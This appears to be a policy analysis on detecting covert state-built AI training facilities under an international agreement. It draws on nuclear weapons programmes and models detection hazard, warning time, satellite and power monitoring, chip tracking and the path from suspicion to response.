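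Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They found a "dead zone", with almost no agreements, for technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons. Battleships were widely integrated with other shipping but easy to recognise, so countries could use their own intelligence to check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930.

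Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the nuclear industry is largely separate from the rest of the economy, which made intrusive inspections tolerable. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only from the nuclear industry.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse access because AI will be part of so many other activities. If they are right, the nuclear record is too optimistic a model for AI, because a covert builder would face weaker inspections than Iran did and could spend less time on concealment.

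A War on the Rocks article applies the same measures to computing hardware and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. It places a training cluster between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where one fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons. The cluster is a large physical installation with a concentrated supply chain. But it may also run commercial products and intelligence work, so detailed monitoring could reveal a country's computing capacity and a company's methods. The article calls for monitoring systems that provide evidence of compliance without revealing those secrets, but says it is conjecture whether this would work against a state.

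The two accounts differ partly because Vaynman and Volpe classify AI systems by their purpose, while War on the Rocks classifies the machines that train them. If an agreement required states to declare every large cluster, an inspector who found an undeclared one would not need to know what its models were for. Nuclear safeguards already work this way, since states may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if they declare the plant. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who made the same distinction in 1967, saying that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspection.

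The dead-zone argument is therefore strongest against checks on declared data centres and weaker for a new hidden site, whose existence would itself be the violation. A converted factory falls in between, because it looks like ordinary industry until someone goes inside.

A technology's place on these measures can also change. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify the purpose of most Soviet satellites, and the treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit had no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. AI hardware's place could improve if chips could provide proof of how their owners had used them. Baker's cautious optimism about AI treaties depends on such chips, and he lists the technology among the preparations still to be made.

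### How far to trust the analogy

Defenders of the analogy can point out that it rests on what states have done. Without it, estimates of how much secrecy slows a project would rest almost entirely on intuition, and the record shows that some of those intuitions are wrong. A secret site need not be remote, since Iraq hid work beside buildings that inspectors knew. The people who set up the early IAEA system assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, but Baker notes that this did not happen in Iraq.

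Baker finds what followed encouraging. States gave the IAEA stronger powers after 1991, and the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Earlier inspections repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Baker acknowledges that states currently care less about AI security than about nuclear security, and may be less willing to accept burdensome checks. He did the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

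A list of exposed programmes can't show how many others stayed hidden. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993. If he had said nothing, historians might still be arguing about whether the weapons existed. A successful nuclear programme often becomes known through a test or a deliberate announcement, because a bomb can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. The owner of a secret AI model could use it for research or cyber operations without announcing it, so the record of AI projects could have larger gaps.

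Public lists of large AI facilities are far from complete, even for facilities that are not secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10–20% of those in existence. Intelligence agencies would find a larger share.

Exposed programmes are probably also slower than the ones that stay hidden. Suppose equal numbers of projects take two years and six years, and each has a 10% chance of exposure in every year it runs. Outsiders would find 19% of the two-year projects and 47% of the six-year ones, or about two and a half slow projects for each fast one. The known projects would take 4.8 years on average, while the average for all projects is four.

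Exposure also distorts the dates of individual cases. Nobody knows when Al Kibar would have started operating, because Israel destroyed it first, and negotiations delayed Natanz after it was discovered. The table has only five programmes, two of them in the same country, so one unusual case can change any average.

Rapid technical change also limits what past weapons programmes can teach, even about future nuclear ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that inspectors and intelligence agencies kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. But it also says that technologies for hiding programmes and for finding them are both improving, and in its simulations uncertainty grows when one kind improves faster than the other. In AI, the facilities themselves change too. As chips become more efficient, a signal that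 would have exposed a facility when planners chose its site may be much weaker by the time it opens.

These objections apply most strongly to using the duration of nuclear projects to estimate that of data centre projects. Fordow's five years are little help in estimating how long electricians would need to fit out a converted factory. The ratio of covert to open construction time depends less on the technology, because guarding entrances, vetting workers and buying through intermediaries slow many kinds of building in similar ways. That ratio is 1 to 1.3 in the nuclear pairs, and correcting for Fordow's small size would raise it. A factor of 1.5 to 2 is therefore reasonable for a covert data centre, and a factor of three is at the high end of the range. Both estimates rest on very few cases, all of which were eventually discovered.

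## How the risk of discovery changes the timeline

Outsiders eventually learned of every weapons programme in that comparison, and a covert training facility would also have to be finished before someone found it. Analysts therefore need to estimate the time to discovery as well as the time to build. A six-year build could succeed if nobody was looking in the right place, but even a three-year build would probably fail if rivals were almost certain to find the site within a year.

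### Hazard and survival

Detection hazard is the chance per unit of time that someone discovers a project that has stayed hidden so far. Survival probability is the chance that the project is still hidden after a given time. If the hazard is the same every year:

survival probability = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^(number of years)

If the risk of discovery is 20% a year, a three-year project has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of finishing undiscovered. The table applies the formula to other cases, including the median total times for a facility with 100,000 H100e, which are 21 months with a suitable state site and 48 months with a new one.

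| Yearly chance of discovery | 21 months | 3 years | 48 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 73% | 66% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 51% | 41% | 11% |
| 40% | 41% | 22% | 13% | under 1% |

The weapons record gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. The five programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 31 years between the start of construction and public exposure, which corresponds to a yearly chance of discovery of about 15%. Excluding the long Soviet programme raises this to about 23%, and counting all five from their first known work lowers it to about 9%. The true rate would be lower if other programmes were never found, and higher if intelligence agencies knew about some of the sites long before the public did. A yearly rate of 20% is therefore a plausible assumption rather than a measured value.

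Strong inspection systems may do better. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports that the strongest ones detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were at most a few attempts. If there were three, a system with a 50% chance of catching each would still catch them all one time in eight.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of discovery matters most for long projects. Suppose that chance is 5% for half of all projects and 35% for the other half. The average is 20%, but about 31% of the projects would go undiscovered for ten years, almost three times the share in the table. Nearly all of these would be projects with the 5% chance.

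Failing to find a covert project is also only weak evidence that none exists. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has started one, and such a project would have a 20% chance of being discovered each year, three years without a discovery should lower the government's estimate only to about 11%.

### Warning time

Warning time runs from the discovery of a project to the date on which it would have reached its goal. A discovery in the last month counts as a success in the survival table but gives governments almost no time to act. With a 20% yearly chance of discovery, the chance of getting enough warning is:

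| Warning needed | 21-month project | 48-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 32% | 59% |
| At least 6 months | 24% | 54% |
| At least 12 months | 15% | 49% |
| At least 24 months | none | 36% |

A builder who already has a site with power is therefore less likely to be discovered, and any discovery is more likely to come too late.

Warning time also depends on what a government wants to prevent. The figures above count the time until a frontier-scale training run ends. A facility could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within days of starting to train, so a government that wants to prevent that loses most of the roughly ten months the facility is expected to spend running.

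### Speed against secrecy

A builder can finish sooner by hiring more people, but each of them might reveal the project. In the simplest model the hazard rises in proportion to the workforce, and building time falls in proportion:

total risk = (*k* × *N*) × (*W* ÷ *N*) = *k* × *W*

A project that needs *W* worker-years of labour takes *W*/*N* years with *N* workers. If each worker adds a hazard of *k* per year, the total hazard over the project is *kN* × *W*/*N* = *kW*, so hiring more people leaves it unchanged. The probability that the project survives undiscovered is *e*^(−*kW*).

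In the earlier illustration, a facility for 100,000 H100e with older chips required 650 person-years of labour. A crew of 500 would need 16 months, and a crew of 2,000 would need four. If every 500 workers add 0.2 a year to the hazard of discovery, both crews would have a 77% chance of finishing construction undiscovered. The larger crew would still reduce the warning time, because a discovery halfway through would leave two months of construction instead of eight.

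Real projects differ from this model in ways that can favour either a smaller or a larger crew. For example, satellites pass over a site however many people work there, so some of the hazard does not depend on the size of the workforce. If this adds a constant 0.2 a year to the hazard, the chance of finishing undiscovered falls to about 59% for the smaller crew and 72% for the larger one, which is safer because it finishes sooner.

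Construction also takes a minimum amount of time, however large the crew. If 2,000 workers needed a full year instead of four months, their chance of finishing undiscovered would drop to about 37%, compared with 59% for the crew of 500.

Workers also differ in how much they know about the site. A few engineers know its purpose, while most of the crew may see only an industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the number and loyalty of a violator's accomplices as the main unknown in how well whistleblower programmes would work. A state that had to hire quickly might vet people less carefully, which would make the risk of discovery grow faster than the number of workers.

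By the same arithmetic, secrecy measures that slow the work do not always lower a project's total risk of discovery. If they double its length, they lower the total risk only if they cut the yearly risk by about half or more, for instance from 20% to below about 11%.

### Which evidence appears at which stage

The risk of discovery changes during a project because different traces appear at different times. The last column of the table below gives the longest warning each kind of evidence could provide for a new site with 100,000 H100e, using the central estimates for each stage.

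| Evidence | Most informative | What a verifier could infer | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Before and during construction | How many chips are missing, but rarely where they are | 4 years or more |
| Supplier and financial data | From the first equipment orders | That someone is equipping an undeclared site | 3 to 3.5 years |
| Human sources | Throughout, and more as staff numbers grow | What the site is for | 4 years |
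| Satellite images | During construction | That a large building is going up, and later how it is cooled | 2 to 3 years |
| Power and heat | During operation | That the site is running, and roughly how large it is | 10 months |

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which borrows its name from anti-money-laundering checks, lists financial and commercial records that a verifier could check, including ownership chains, imports of server equipment, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. Each has many innocent explanations, so a verifier would learn most from several unusual records that point to the same place.

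Satellite analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI estimates a site's power use from the number and diameter of its cooling fans and the area each unit covers. This works well for open sites, where researchers can also consult building permits and local legal documents, as 404 Media reports. A covert builder would file misleading documents or none, so estimates made from the same kind of images would probably be less accurate for a hidden site.

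*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives satellite images and open-source information only a supporting role. It relies more on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, which are three of the six methods it says could each provide separate evidence of compliance. The other three monitor the chips, from inside or with external devices, and can't reveal an undeclared site. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well these methods would work.

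The timing of the evidence matters as much as its quality. Suppose the yearly chance of discovery is 5% before construction, 20% during construction and 40% once the site has power. A 48-month project might spend 14, 24 and 10 months in the three stages, and a 21-month conversion might spend 4, 7 and 10. These rates are invented, but they show how the two cases differ:

| Outcome | New site, 48 months | Converted building, 21 months |
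|---|---|---|
| Discovered before first power | 40% | 14% |
| Discovered during operation | 21% | 30% |
| Never discovered before finishing | 39% | 56% |

Two-thirds of the discoveries at the new site come before first power, whereas two-thirds of those at the converted building come after it, when less than ten months of warning remains.

### Detection by size and access

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find a facility that nobody is deliberately hiding if it is larger than about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW. Below that, both the cooling equipment and the power use start to look ordinary.

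| Facility | Cooling equipment | Other sites with similar power use | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | Good |
| 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus other businesses | Much lower |
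| 100 H100e | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of American businesses | Almost none |

The 10 MW limit rests on one open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on known data centres. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four cases are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a method that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

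Because the limit is on power, a facility can fit more computing under it as chips improve. With chips two years newer than the H100, 10 MW would run about 20,000 H100e, and with chips four years newer, about 50,000. A facility with 100,000 H100e would exceed the limit in both cases.

Each method also requires different access. Verifiers can use satellites without permission. Drones and aircraft provide much sharper images, but a state can close its airspace. Monitoring power use requires a utility's cooperation, and a government could forbid the utility to cooperate. Sensors that detect vibration or noise have to be near the site, so verifiers can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. The methods that depend on the host state's cooperation are therefore weakest against the states most able to build a large covert facility, unless an agreement guarantees access.

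Koopmanschap and Barten caution that when a state is actively concealing a facility, verifiers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that what it could achieve is very uncertain. Their size limit is therefore a reasonable guide to what satellites can find when nobody interferes, but it is optimistic about finding a covert project.

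### The detection component of the AI 2040 model

The AI 2040 model counts discovery twice, in its estimate of how many chips China could divert undetected and in the chance that the United States finds the project while it is running.

Its first input is the location of the chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centres that governments could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment for those sites would take one to two years to prepare.

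Estimates also depend on the size of the covert project. In the scenario's covert branch, China has about 500,000 H100e, which would need roughly 100 MW even with chips four years newer than the H100. That is ten times the threshold for open-source satellite detection. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes the project as hidden under a hydroelectric dam. Such a site could have its own power supply, so monitoring the public grid might reveal little.

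In the model, detection also improves with time. One of the scenario's authors thinks the United States would very likely find a project of this size with existing methods. The author is more confident that no such project could remain hidden by 2040, because governments would have better lie detectors and ways to verify how chips are used without exposing private data. Neither technology is ready for this use, so the 2040 prediction depends on research that may not succeed.

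If the yearly chance of discovery rises over time, the danger comes mainly from covert projects that can finish in the early years. At 10% a year for five years and 40% a year for the next five, 59% of projects would last the first five years, but only about 5% would last the decade. That risk of discovery would be enough for the AI Futures Project's purposes if a covert project needs more than ten years, but not if the project stole a model close to the frontier and needed only two or three.

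If covert AI projects were discovered at the historical rate for weapons programmes, 9% to 23% a year, about 7% to 39% of them would stay hidden for ten years. The rate for AI may be higher, because a large training site needs far more power than Iran's centrifuge plants did. But some of the weapons programmes faced regular inspections, which an AI agreement might not secure, so the rate could also be lower.

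### Finding sites or tracking chips

Some researchers think verifiers should concentrate on chips, because a determined state may be able to hide a building. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, and Koopmanschap and Barten provide much of the argument for it. They expect the search for hidden facilities to become unworkable before any other part of an agreement, since the computing needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Chip tracking doesn't depend on a facility's size in the same way, because inspectors record each chip at the factory. If tracking worked perfectly, verifiers would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

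Public data seem to support this view. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to their owners, but has located data centres holding only about 15% of them. The advantage of tracking is smaller than this gap suggests, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and an owner's name does not reveal where a chip is.

Chip records can be very incomplete. C4ADS could document only a tiny fraction of the chips that Epoch AI believes smugglers brought into China. An agreement would give inspectors much better records than C4ADS had, but better records of new chips would not help them find a stockpile that a state hid before signing.

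The better method therefore depends on where the project gets its chips. A builder who needs 1 million H100e and receives 40,000 a month has to evade the tracking system for about two years, and each delivery adds to the risk of discovery. A builder with 100,000 chips already in storage faces no further risk from tracking, so verifiers would have to rely on human sources, supplier records and satellite images. Tracking is the better way to limit the size of a covert facility, but it can't replace the search for sites in the first years of an agreement, when undeclared stockpiles matter most.

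Koopmanschap and Barten similarly say that the success of verification depends on finding hidden capacity, but they don't conclude that most research effort should go toward finding it, because progress on tracking and monitoring may be easier.

### Suspicion, proof and response

Discovery usually happens in stages. An analyst first notices something odd enough to justify a closer look. Proof comes next, meaning evidence strong enough to convince other governments, followed by a response that stops or delays the project. These stages can be years apart. Western governments suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme for ten years before a defector gave them a detailed account.

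Suspicion is hard to turn into proof because there are so many innocent sites. Suppose 1,000 sites draw a steady 10 MW or more, and one of them is a covert training facility. A test that flags 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones would flag about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have only a 2% chance of being the covert one. A site also flagged by a second, independent test of the same accuracy would have a 24% chance. With a third such test, the chance would rise to about 85%, but the chance that every test would flag the covert site would fall to 73%.

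Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with power data because a building that looks normal may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. The tests are less independent when a builder works to defeat them all, so three clean results would be less reassuring than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

Inspection rights could shorten this step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a state might refuse to cooperate, but that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation, following a practice in nuclear non-proliferation. Other governments could then act without proving what was inside the building, provided they were willing to. A comment in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* argues that the people in charge can explain away evidence even when it appears.

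The warning that remains for a response is:

useful warning = warning time − time to confirm − time to decide and act

Suppose analysts become suspicious 12 months after a state decides to build and take six months to confirm their suspicion, and governments then need another six to agree and act. The response would come at month 24, halfway through a 48-month project but three months after a 21-month project had finished.

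Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops at detection, but a faster response can help as much as better detection. In the 21-month project, with a 20% yearly chance that suspicion arises, governments that need 12 months to confirm and act would be in time in only 15% of cases. Cutting the 12 months to three would raise this to 28%. With a 12-month response, verifiers would have to double the hazard rate of detection to get the same result, raising the yearly chance of suspicion from 20% to 36%.
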